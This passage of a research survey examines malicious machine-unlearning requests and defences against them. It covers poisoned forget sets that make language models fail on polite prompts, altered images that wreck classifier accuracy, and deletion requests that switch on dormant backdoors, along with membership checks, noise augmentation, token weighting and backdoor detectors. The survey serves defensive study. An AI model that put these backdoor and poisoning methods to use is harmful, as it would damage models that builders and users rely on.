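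Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference between the models. The method can work very well on Mistral, as it did with GD on the real people in RWKU. Benign-trigger utility rose from 0.289 to 0.797, close to the 0.812 that the model scored before any unlearning, while the forget score stayed at about 0.02. With NPO, utility rose from 0.392 to 0.506, just short of the honest 0.536, but the forget score also rose, from 0.064 to 0.151.

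They suspect that the similarity between the forget data and the retain data matters. In TOFU, both are about invented authors and written in the same style, so suppressing one tends to suppress the other. Texts about two different celebrities are less alike, which may make it easier for the scope term to strengthen the right answers. That could explain why TOFU is harder, but not why LLaMA handled it and Mistral didn't.

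With GD on LLaMA, forgetting weakened, as the forget score rose from 0.008 to 0.199, but the score stayed well below the 0.39 of a comparable model that never saw the forgotten authors. It varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.109. Under LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, results were mixed. Benign-trigger utility with NPO rose from 0.345 to 0.763, above the honest level, but with GD it rose from 0.093 to only 0.458, compared with an honest level of 0.737.

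Ren and colleagues did not test Scope-aware Unlearning on an honest request, which is an important control. A developer who can't tell honest requests from poisoned ones would have to use the scope term for all of them, and most would presumably be honest. If Mistral loses a quarter of its clean utility each time, as it did with NPO under attack, that is a large loss to accept for protection against a rare event.

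Choosing $\eta$ is a related difficulty. Ren and colleagues list values from 2 to 12 on TOFU and values of 10 or 40 on RWKU, but don't say how they chose them. If the builder can find a good value only by measuring the score on polite questions, the builder needs to know the attacker's word after all. Trying several common words from the submitted file might be an adequate substitute for knowing it.

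In the joined prompts used for training, "please" belongs to the forgotten question and the model answers the other one, whereas in the test prompts "please" is part of the question the model should answer. LLaMA's training generalized to this different case, which makes its results more convincing. Nobody appears to have tested an attacker who knows about the scope term and designs the request around it.

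### Adding noise to the retaining loss

Dang and colleagues proposed a different change, random noise augmentation, as a remedy for the accidental triggers they had found. Many unlearning methods keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the updated model for drifting away from it on the retain data. Dang and colleagues add a little random noise to one layer of the frozen copy, so that the updated model trains towards a slightly blurred target. For methods that scramble internal representations, with the noise in the layer that the loss compares, the retaining loss becomes

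$$L_r = \lVert z_\theta - (z_{\text{ref}} + \delta)\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I),$$

where $z_\theta$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' representations of the same retain text and $\nu$ sets the amount of noise. The hope is that a model trained this way will be less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that a stray word from the forget data causes.

On MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2" inserted, the noise restored about 66% of the lost accuracy on average for methods that scramble representations, and about 52% for NPO and related methods. Recovery varied widely, with one version of NPO regaining 18.5% of its lost accuracy and a version of preference training with refusals regaining 91.4%. More noise helped up to a point, then made results worse. Scores on eight other benchmarks mostly changed by less than a percentage point, although one NPO model lost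 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. If $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation, averaging the loss above over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L_r] = \lVert z_\theta - z_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 + \nu d.$$

The extra term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so on average the noise doesn't change the direction of training. In this version, any benefit must come from the randomness of the individual steps. Dang and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that the finished model's representations contain the noise. Even with that assumption, their formula for the probability that the model resists the stray word never exceeds one half.

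Their tests cover only accidental damage, which they define as ordinary users happening to mention a term from the forget data. Their analysis assumes that a stray word shifts the representation by a small random amount centred on zero. A poisoned request trains the model to react consistently to one word, so the shift would probably be larger and point in much the same direction each time. Small noise in every direction seems a poor match for such a shift. Scope-aware Unlearning has the advantage of training on the attacker's actual word.

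### Giving more weight to the informative words

Most of the words in a forgotten answer don't need to be forgotten. In the TOFU answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", only the last two words answer the question. Two methods from 2026 try to concentrate the forgetting loss on the words that do. This might help against an attack that works through "please" and "then".

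Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use the model's uncertainty to decide which words matter. At position $t$ in an answer of $n$ tokens, they calculate the entropy of the model's prediction and turn it into a weight:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{n H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}.$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at that position. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is about 1.39, so that position gets roughly 25 times the weight. The forgetting loss is then the gradient ascent loss with each token's log-probability multiplied by its weight.

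After a Llama model with 1 billion parameters unlearned 10% of TOFU with this method, the average probability of the informative words was 0.415. A model retrained without the forgotten authors, the standard for comparison, also gave them 0.415, while plain gradient ascent left them at 0.578.

In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) learn the token weights during unlearning. A small scorer takes the model's internal representation at each token and assigns the token a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, and the scorer learns to pick tokens that the model can stop predicting without doing worse on the retain data. When an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model unlearned 10% of TOFU, a judge model's score for the forgotten answers fell by 95.2%, while its score for the retained answers fell by 3.5%.

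Better weights explain only part of the improvement. Yüce and colleagues scored methods on the 1-billion-parameter model by taking the percentage reduction on forgotten answers and subtracting the percentage loss on retained ones. Their full method scored 78.1 and Koh and colleagues' entropy weighting scored 39.4, but the full method also uses a bounded forgetting loss, which stops lowering a token's probability once it is low enough. With plain gradient ascent, the learned weights scored 27.2, below the entropy weights. Even exact labels for the informative words scored only 39.5 with gradient ascent, compared with 86.2 with a bounded loss.

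Neither paper reports a test on a poisoned request, and the form of the loss gives little reason to expect that weighting would stop the attack. The weights apply only to the words that the model should stop producing, so in a question-and-answer request they don't cover the attacker's "please", which is in the question. They change how hard training pushes against each answer word, but every term of the loss still depends on the whole question. If weighting makes training mostly spare the ordinary words, the model could respond to a polite question with a fluent sentence that contains a wrong fact, which a user would find harder to recognise as a failure than gibberish or a refusal.

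When the forget data is running prose, as in RWKU, the inserted word gets its own weight, but that weight isn't necessarily small. Entropy measures how hard a position is to predict, and many different words could start a sentence, so even a common word like "Then" might get a large weight when inserted there. A weight of zero wouldn't solve the problem either, because "Then" would still be part of the context for every word after it.

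Another weakness of the learned weights is that they depend on the retain data to show which forgetting does harm. If "please" is rare in that data, a model can learn to fail on polite questions with little drop in its retain score, so the scorer gets almost no signal of the harm. The Stealthy Attack relies on this gap. A builder could narrow it by combining token weighting with either common words added to the retain questions or the scope term, which works with any unlearning objective. No one appears to have published a test of either combination against a poisoned request.

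## Checking that the forget data was really in the training set

Unlike the defences described so far, a membership check depends on where the forget data came from. It compares the submitted data with a record of the training data and rejects anything that doesn't match. If it worked perfectly, it would stop every attack that alters the forget data, including the Stealthy Attack's politely reworded questions.

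### What altered forget data can do

Most unlearning algorithms are built on the assumption that the forget data belongs to the training set. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't, and ran the main test of checking for membership in the training set, using image classifiers.

A simple linear classifier shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the builder trains it by adding up $y\,x$ over all the training examples, where $x$ is an example's features and $y$ is its label, either 1 or −1. To unlearn some examples, the builder subtracts their terms from the sum. With genuine data, this gives exactly the retrained model. If the user submits an altered copy $x'$ in place of each original $x$, the result is

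$$h' = \sum_{D_r} y\,x \;-\; \sum_{D_f} y\,(x' - x).$$

The first sum is the retrained model, and the second is an error that is zero only when the copies are exact. Huang and colleagues proved that, for random data with many dimensions, small alterations can make this error large enough for the classifier to get every retained example wrong, even if the algorithm unlearns perfectly after honest requests.

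The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The attacker took between 10 and 100 real training images, changed their pixels slightly and asked the builder to unlearn the altered images. In the strongest setting, where the attacker had full access to the model, unlearning by gradient ascent reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Honest requests of the same sizes left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 87% to 88%.

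These are the worst results over five sets of images and many attack settings. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was nearly as large, at least 80 points for every request size. On ImageNet, ten altered images lowered test accuracy by 35 points on average, with a standard deviation just as large. Using 100 images lowered it by 88 points almost every time.

The attack is harder without full access to the model. Huang and colleagues' abstract says that an attacker who can only query the model's loss can reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.5%. But the largest drop in their detailed results for this attacker is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at about 50%. An attacker can also prepare the images on a similar model and hope they work on the real one. Ten images prepared this way lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data by up to 68 points, but 100 images lowered it by less than 4.

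Adding a retaining loss didn't protect the model, but this was a weak test because unlearning 100 images or fewer took a single training step. One of the retaining losses penalises the new model for drifting from the old one, and the two are identical at the first step, so that loss has no effect. Training for longer on retain data might recover some of the accuracy.

### Six ways to compare an image with the records

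A builder needs a rule for deciding whether a submitted image $x$ matches one of the stored training images $x_i$. The usual rule is to accept it if

$$\min_i\, d(x, x_i) \le \tau,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and $\tau$ is a threshold that the builder sets. Huang and colleagues tested six measures.

| Scheme | What the builder stores | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | A short code for each image | Whether each part of the image is brighter than the image's average |
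| Difference hashing | A short code for each image | Whether each part is brighter than the part next to it |
| Perceptual hashing | A short code for each image | The broad patterns of light and dark, ignoring fine detail |
| Wavelet hashing | A short code for each image | Broad patterns again, extracted with a different mathematical transform |
| LPIPS | A neural network's representation of each image | How far apart the two representations are |
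| Pixel distance | Every training image in full | The differences between individual pixels |

All six checks tolerate small changes, because an honest user's copy may not be identical to the stored file. To imitate such copies, Huang and colleagues resaved 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at various quality settings, all of which discard some detail. A useful check would accept these copies and reject the attacker's.

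They scored each scheme by its AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds at once. Ignoring ties, it equals

$$\Pr\big[d_{\text{malicious}} > d_{\text{honest}}\big],$$

the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image is further from the records than a randomly chosen honest copy. A score of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

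When the attacker could change the pixels by any amount, most scores were above 0.7, and LPIPS did especially well. Limiting the total size of the changes made the attack slightly less damaging, but many scores fell well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the worst. The malicious images were now closer to the originals than the honest JPEGs were, so at a typical threshold, such a check rejects a larger share of honest copies than of malicious ones.

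The scores combine all thresholds, so they don't give a single detection rate and false rejection rate for each scheme. But even a fairly good check would reject many honest users if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90% of malicious requests but rejects 10% of honest ones. For every attacker it stops, it turns away about 110 honest users, some of whom have a legal right to the deletion.

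The failure isn't surprising, since the attacker decides how large the changes are, while ordinary compression isn't adjusted to fit the threshold. As long as small changes still do enough damage, the attacker can stay closer to the original than compression does. Huang and colleagues' attacker only limited the pixel changes and didn't try to fool any particular hash, so an attacker who targeted the hash might do better. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the schemes may behave differently on full-size photographs. The test also didn't include cropped images or screenshots, which honest users might well submit.

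The checks still have some value. Huang and colleagues also built requests from random pixels, which lowered accuracy on the retained data by up to 67 points, and from images in a different dataset, which lowered it by up to 31. They expect the checks to catch both, so a loose check would force the attacker to obtain real training images first.

Huang and colleagues obtained these results in 2024 and presented them at the ICLR conference in 2025. Later papers on "verification" often address a different problem. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) uses the word to mean checking whether the provider has really forgotten the data, in order to protect the user. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) is also about checking the provider, and it still defines the forget set as part of the training set, an assumption that Huang and colleagues had shown to be dangerous.

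### Exact matching

Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the six schemes can filter out malicious requests without seriously harming honest ones. That conclusion applies to checks that accept near matches. A builder could instead require an exact match by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file into a short code and gives an unrelated code if even one pixel changes. The builder stores the codes of all the training files and rejects any submission whose code isn't on the list. This blocks every altered image, but also every honest copy that somebody has resized, compressed or converted to another format.

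Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, discuss this trade-off for a cloud service that runs a model for its developer. Their attack needs only query access to the model. The attacker changes images so that the model is less certain of their class, then asks the service to unlearn them. When the request covered 400 of CIFAR-10's airplane images, accuracy on airplanes fell to about 30%, compared with 82% after an honest request. With 2,000 images, it fell to about 2%.

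The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. Of the 878 test airplanes the model classified correctly before unlearning, it labelled 378 as cats after a version of the attack aimed at the cat class, compared with 5 after an honest request. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack lowered overall accuracy much less, by under one point.

Exact hashing would stop all of this, but Hu and colleagues see two problems with it. First, the service could reject valid deletion requests, because a user's image may change on its way there, for example when software converts a PNG file to JPEG. Refusing a valid deletion risks a fine under European data protection law. Second, hashing could weaken privacy. In their scenario, the service deliberately doesn't hold the training data, and a list of hashes would let it work out whether a particular person's file was in the training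 set. They don't measure how often either problem would occur.

The privacy objection is weaker when the builder already holds the training data, because it can run the check without sharing the hashes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes an earlier framework in which the trainer keeps one list of hashes for the training data and another for the deleted data, so it can later prove to users that it processed their deletion requests. A builder could also check requests against the first list, but it has to hash the training data before discarding it, or it will have nothing to compare a request with.

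Hu and colleagues also consider membership inference, which guesses from the model's behaviour whether an example was in the training set. This needs no stored records, but it takes a lot of computation, is often wrong and works poorly on models that generalise well. It therefore seems a bad basis for refusing somebody's legal request.

### Unlearning the stored copy

Huang and colleagues suggest a better use of near matching, in which the builder searches the training set for the image closest to the submitted one and puts that stored image in the forget set. The attacker's pixel changes then never reach the unlearning algorithm, and an honest user who submits a compressed copy still gets their image unlearned.

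The attacker can still choose which training images to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each with gradient ascent. The error rate on the retained data was 3.8% after unlearning a normal set and 30.9% after unlearning the worst. That is an increase of 27 points, whereas ten altered images lowered accuracy on the same data by up to 94 points. Checking that the images were in the training set therefore prevented most of the damage in this comparison, although an attacker who searched more cleverly than by random drawing could probably find worse sets.

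A search for the closest match always returns an image, even if the requested image was never in the training set. Without a distance limit, the builder might delete a stranger's photograph. The builder would also need to check that the person requesting deletion has a right to the matched image.

A service with user accounts can avoid the search by letting users select their own uploads from a list. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* that some unlearning methods need only an item's index in such a list, and that attacks which alter the data fail against these methods. This seems the cleanest solution where it is possible, but it doesn't help people whose data the builder collected without their involvement.

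### Harmful requests for genuine training data

Ma and colleagues designed an attack that passes even an exact check. The attacker contributes specially prepared images before training and later asks the builder to delete those same images. Their hashes match the records because the images were in the training set.

The prepared images are synthetic, and each condenses information from many ordinary ones. They harm the model only when the builder unlearns them. Before unlearning, a CIFAR-10 model trained with them had a test accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 89.7% for one trained without them.

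In the main experiment, the attacker knew the whole training set and contributed 100 prepared images (0.2% of the data), with ten per class for CIFAR-10 or one per class for CIFAR-100. The table compares test accuracy after unlearning ordinary images with test accuracy after unlearning the same number of prepared ones. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the parameter changes that the builder recorded when the model trained on the forgotten data. The first-order and second-order methods calculate a correction from the loss gradients, and the second-order method also uses the curvature of the loss.

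| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10: ordinary images | CIFAR-10: prepared images | CIFAR-100: ordinary images | CIFAR-100: prepared images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 86.0% | 10.3% | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% | 63.4% | 41.8% |
| First-order | 89.3% | 67.4% | 63.0% | 35.6% |
| Second-order | 89.6% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 42.9% |

Every method lost at least 19 points more on the prepared images. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less. With 2% of CIFAR-10, the extra loss under the last three methods was 11 to 14 points. In another test, on a selection of classes from Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), the attacker had none of the training data and made the images from a related public dataset. The extra loss under those methods was only 5 to 11 points.

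The accuracy appears to fall because approximate unlearning removes far more than retraining would. Ma and colleagues instead say that the prepared images contain a lot of information, which the model inevitably loses when it forgets them. But their model trained without those images was just as accurate, so a builder who honoured the request by retraining would lose practically no accuracy, because the other 50,000 images still contain the information.

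That suggests that training on the retained images could repair much of the damage. Ma and colleagues' results don't show whether this defence would work, because they assumed that the provider can't fine-tune the model on other people's data. They reasoned that doing so after every request would raise privacy concerns and let attackers overload the service.

On CIFAR-10, five detectors designed to find poisoned training data caught between 57.5% and 100% of the examples from three standard backdoor attacks, but none of the prepared images. The detectors look for features typical of backdoors, such as representations that clearly differ from those of clean data, and the prepared images don't have those features. A human reviewer might still notice them.

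Ma and colleagues propose two other defences without testing them. The builder could watch for examples that are unusually hard to unlearn, or measure the model's accuracy on a validation set after each deletion. The second is simple and should work well against the attacks in this section, because they cause large drops in accuracy. Any builder who tests a model before releasing it would notice a fall from 89% to 70% or to 4%. For attacks aimed at a single class, like some of those by Huang and colleagues, the builder would have to test each class separately. The Stealthy Attack is much harder to notice this way because it barely changes how the model responds to ordinary prompts.

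After an alarm, the builder can protect other users by going back to the earlier model, but it must still carry out the deletion if the data was genuine. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes a proposal to process the request but leave out items whose gradients differ from those of other items in the same class. Like high-loss filtering, this denies a full deletion to honest users with unusual data.

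Retraining would honour the request and avoid the damage that approximate methods add, but it can't prevent harm from losing the data itself. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, measured this harm by training a model on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then deleting 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retraining after each batch. Deleting random images left accuracy at 83.2%, about five points below where it started. Accuracy fell to 62.7% when they repeatedly chose the images that contributed most to it, by an approximate measure.

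Handling all the deletion requests together stops anyone from adjusting later requests to the results of earlier ones. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that this makes no difference against the best possible attacker who knows the whole training set. The retrained model depends only on which data is left, so such an attacker can work out the most harmful deletions in advance.

This attack took more than a third of the training data, though, whereas Ma and colleagues did comparable damage with 0.2% of theirs. Few attackers will control a third of a training set. For genuine records, then, the unlearning method seems to matter much more than the check on the request. SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the new model to imitate the old one except on the forget data, also lost much less accuracy than retraining did in Cianfarani and Cohen's experiment.

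### What carries over to language models

Huang et al., Hu et al. and Ma et al. all worked with image classifiers, where an unlearning request refers to particular files. For a language model, the request may instead contain a paraphrase or description of the data, and the same fact may appear in hundreds of documents with different wording. Checking for exact matches in the training set would reject most such requests, even honest ones.

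Near matching has the same weakness for text as for images. One simple measure of similarity divides the number of different words that two sentences share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the training record is "Who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*?" The attacker submits "Could you please tell me who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*?", which contains all six of the record's words and five others, so it scores 6/11, or 0.55. An honest user asks "Which author is behind *Watermelon on the Moon*?", which shares four of the ten distinct words in the two questions, so it scores 4/10, or 0.40. Any threshold that accepts the honest question also accepts the poisoned one. A measure based on meaning would probably do no better, since adding "please" to a question hardly changes its meaning.

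Unlearning the stored copy looks more promising. The builder would use the request only to find the matching training text, then unlearn that text in its original wording, so the attacker's extra "please" would never reach the model. This resembles MAGE but keeps the link to particular documents. Nobody seems to have tried it against the Stealthy Attack. It requires the training text, which a company that adapts somebody else's open model usually doesn't have.

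Requests to delete genuine training data would still pass this check, including the selected TOFU deletions that Chen, Zhao and colleagues used. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025) examines a related danger, in which unlearning requests that look legitimate weaken a language model's safety training.

Such requests needn't be malicious, either. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a language model trained on romance novels, whose authors vote in their guild to all request deletion. Every record would be genuine and every author would be within their rights, but the model could lose much of its ability to write romance.

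## Deletion requests that switch on a backdoor planted during training

The images Ma and colleagues prepared lower a model's accuracy when the builder deletes them, so an accuracy test would reveal the damage. Other attackers use a deletion to activate a backdoor, which may hardly change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A backdoor that waits for a deletion

Before training, the attacker contributes images that teach the model to link a trigger with a chosen class. The attacker also makes sure that other training data suppresses this link, usually a second group of images that resemble the triggered ones but have the right labels. The two influences roughly cancel out, so the trained model mostly ignores the trigger. Later, the attacker asks the builder to delete the second group. The request passes a hash check because the images are genuine training records. Deleting them removes the opposing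 influence and activates the backdoor.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested an early attack of this kind in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024). They altered 0.5% to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing any labels. Before any deletion, the trigger worked 23% to 37% of the time. The attacker then requested the deletion of chosen images making up 1.6% to 6.4% of the training set, after which the trigger worked 45% to 86% of the time. When the same number of random images were deleted instead, it worked only 13% to 31% of the time, so the increase depended on which images were deleted. However, the attacker needed many images to choose from and had contributed 10% to 50% of the training set.

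The same paper describes a version with no altered training data, in which the attacker works out the trigger and the deletion request together. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 58% to 92% of the time with three approximate unlearning methods, compared with about 2% for a baseline that used random deletions and a random trigger. This comparison doesn't show how much the deletion contributed, because a pattern tuned to a particular model can often make it misclassify images without any backdoor.

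### Defences applied before the deletion

In UNCLEAN, an attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker alters images from the chosen class and from other classes but leaves all the labels correct, so the training data link the trigger to conflicting classes. The attack uses no separate group of suppressing images. The attacker then requests the deletion of clean images from the other classes. Unlearning these images weakens the model's link between the trigger and those classes but leaves its link between the trigger and the chosen class.

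On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 28.3% to 92.7% after Fisher forgetting, an approximate method that decides what to change by measuring each parameter's importance. With four other approximate methods, it reached 78% to 89%. The classifier was rather weak, with about 71% accuracy on the retained data before unlearning, and the backdoor was not fully dormant, since its trigger already worked more than a quarter of the time.

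Arazzi and colleagues say UNCLEAN improves on the 2024 attack by more than 32 percentage points, but the comparison is doubtful. Their figures for the older attack on a ResNet model, 23% before deletion and 45% after, match the published results for an attacker who altered 0.5% of the training data, while UNCLEAN altered about 5%. The older attack reached 86% when the attacker altered 1% of the data and had more images to choose from.

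They also tested three backdoor defences, using Fisher forgetting for the deletion. The table gives attack success rates. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, FashionMNIST has images of clothing, and STL-10 has larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Before deletion | After, no defence | After, Neural Cleanse | After, Cognitive Distillation | After, I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
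| MNIST | 27.7% | 88.2% | 68.1% | 89.1% | 71.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 26.5% | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 59.4% |
| STL-10 | 27.4% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 83.3% | 56.9% |

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that class probably has a backdoor. UNCLEAN spreads its signal over several classes, so no class stands out, and Neural Cleanse never flagged the right class in these experiments. Cognitive Distillation looks for suspicious training images by reducing each image to the few features that determine the model's answer. It removed some of the altered images, but too few to weaken the attack much.

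I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning) doesn't try to identify the trigger or the class. It solves a problem of the form

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are clean images and their labels, $\delta$ is a change added to every image, and $C$ limits its size. The inner step looks for the small change that causes the most errors, and the outer step trains the model to give the right labels despite it. This makes the model less sensitive to small patterns in general, including the trigger, whichever classes the attacker used to hide it. I-BAU was the best of the three on every dataset except MNIST, where Neural Cleanse did slightly better. But at 59.4% on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked about twice as often as before the deletion.

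Arazzi and colleagues chose training-stage defences, so these results don't show what clean fine-tuning after the deletion would do. I-BAU is the closest to that, since it is a kind of further training on clean images. Running it again after the deletion would be an obvious next experiment, because the trigger has a much stronger effect by then and I-BAU's search for the most harmful small change to an image might find it more easily.

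Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried two methods of detecting altered images in the training data, anti-backdoor learning and backdoor defence via unlearning. The 2024 attack still had a high success rate against both.

### Genuine records with correct labels

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* that the deletion requests in UNCLEAN are unrealistic, because the attacker contributes altered images but asks for the deletion of their clean counterparts, which the attacker may not have submitted. In their own attack, the attacker can request the deletion only of images it submitted and the builder used for training. All the images keep their correct labels, so a simple check for mislabelled data wouldn't catch them.

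In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 1% of the training images (about 500) carried the trigger, and another 3% (about 1,500), called camouflage images, suppressed its effect. The attacker then requested the deletion of 250 camouflage images, or 0.5% of the training set.

| Unlearning method | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |
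| PUMA | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |
| SISA | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |

The first-order method applies gradient ascent to the forget data. PUMA estimates how much the deleted images influenced the model and compensates by reweighting the remaining ones. SISA, an exact method, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an image, the builder retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

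Unlearning can strengthen a backdoor even when the deleted images aren't camouflage. In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues applied the first-order method to the clean originals of the 250 images instead, and attack success rose from 12.67% to 36.78%. The update itself could therefore account for about a third of the 75-point rise in the real attack, and removing the camouflage for the rest.

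Another experiment tested how much UNCLEAN depends on requesting deletion of files that weren't training records. One version followed the original procedure, while the other could delete only records that the builder had used for training. The table gives attack success after deletion. ImageNet-10 consists of ten classes from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Original procedure | Training records only |
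|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SISA | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA | 47.4% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-10 | PUMA | 66.2% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-order | 50.3% | 55.4% |

Matching the request to the training records made almost no difference. Success fell in three cases and rose in three, and the average changed by 0.3 points. UNCLEAN did worse in these tests than in Arazzi and colleagues' own experiments, but the models and the number of deleted images differed. The SISA figure for the original procedure is hard to interpret because retraining can leave out only records that were in the training set.

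Zhao and colleagues tested two defences on the activated backdoor, so their results are more relevant to protection after unlearning. The first, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the theory that a backdoor tends to use them. Attack success stayed high until they had removed many neurons, and by then accuracy on clean images had also dropped substantially.

The original version of fine-pruning prunes a network and then retrains it on clean data, but Zhao and colleagues describe only the pruning. Their result therefore shows that removing neurons doesn't repair the model, not whether retraining it on clean data would.

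STRIP, the other defence, checks each input while the model is in use. It blends the input with various clean images and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model confidently gives the same answer each time. An ordinary trigger tends to survive blending and force the same answer, so STRIP flags inputs with unusually low entropy. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of triggered and clean images overlapped heavily both before and after the deletion. On ImageNet-10, the entropy of triggered images rose after the deletion, the opposite of the pattern STRIP detects. Flagging unusually high entropy might have caught some of them, although an attacker who expected this could probably adapt.

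### Why cleaning the forget data can't remove the backdoor

Suppose the training set consists of honest data $D_c$, images that plant the backdoor $D_p$, and images that suppress it $D_m$. If the attacker requests the deletion of $D_m$ and the builder retrains from scratch, the new model is

$$\mathcal{A}\big((D_c \cup D_p \cup D_m) \setminus D_m\big) = \mathcal{A}(D_c \cup D_p).$$

This is exactly the model the builder would have had if the attacker had carried out an ordinary backdoor attack from the start. The unlearning is perfect by the retraining standard, but the model is still harmful because of $D_p$, which nobody has asked the builder to delete.

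*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* gives the clearest evidence. Its attack, BAU, also works when the builder retrains the whole model from scratch. The attacker asks the builder to delete the suppressing images in ten batches, and the builder retrains after each one. The table gives the attack success rate at several points.

| Share of suppressing images deleted | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
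|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 22.1% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 58.9% | 24.8% | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| 100% | 93.9% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 86.8% before the first deletion and 87.0% after the last. BAU plants the backdoor with mislabelled images, which a careful check of the training data might find. Zhao and colleagues' attack doesn't have this weakness. Their SISA result supports the same conclusion, but it isn't clear why retraining without 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images should raise the trigger's success rate to 89%. That deletion still leaves 2.5 camouflage images for every image with the trigger. In models they trained with only two per triggered image, the trigger worked 21.8% of the time, and without any camouflage it worked about 61% of the time. Those comparison models used an attack designed for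 first-order unlearning, which might explain some of the gap. The argument doesn't depend on the 89% figure, because the BAU experiments retrained the whole model.

Rewriting the forget data has no effect when the builder retrains, because retraining doesn't use that data. Filtering can have an effect, but only by keeping some of the data that should be deleted. Suppose a filter had removed a random third of the images from the deletion request in the BAU experiment on CIFAR-10. The builder would have deleted about 67% of the suppressing images, and the attack success rate would have been between the 7.8% measured at 60% and the 20.3% measured at 70%. The backdoor would have stayed mostly inactive because the remaining suppressing images were still in the training set. But the attacker is entitled to have those images deleted and can ask again.

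In this attack, the retained training data contains the images that planted the backdoor, so fine-tuning the model on that data after unlearning could reinforce the backdoor. A builder who plans to fine-tune needs trusted data from another source.

Splitting the data into shards does force the attacker to plant more images. On CIFAR-10, BAU needed 300 backdoor images and 100 suppressing images with one shard, but 1,500 and 1,000 with nine. However, ordinary accuracy also fell from 87.2% to 78.4%, a large loss that would affect all use of the model.

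The equation above suggests an option that takes less work. If the same person contributed both groups of images, the builder could respond to a deletion request by removing all of that person's data. Retraining would then give $\mathcal{A}(D_c)$, a model without the backdoor, and still honour the request in full. Honest users might have more data deleted than they asked, but few would mind. An attacker could get around this with two accounts, and removing all of a very large contributor's data would hurt accuracy. None of these papers tests the idea.

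### Screening requests by their gradients

Arazzi and colleagues believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack with a clean forget set. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a builder can recognise such requests in some other way. One option is to examine the gradients of the data submitted for deletion. Qian, Zhao and colleagues proposed an early version of this in 2023, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning*. Their method repeatedly looks for the requests with the most harmful gradient influence on the unlearned model, then undoes that influence.

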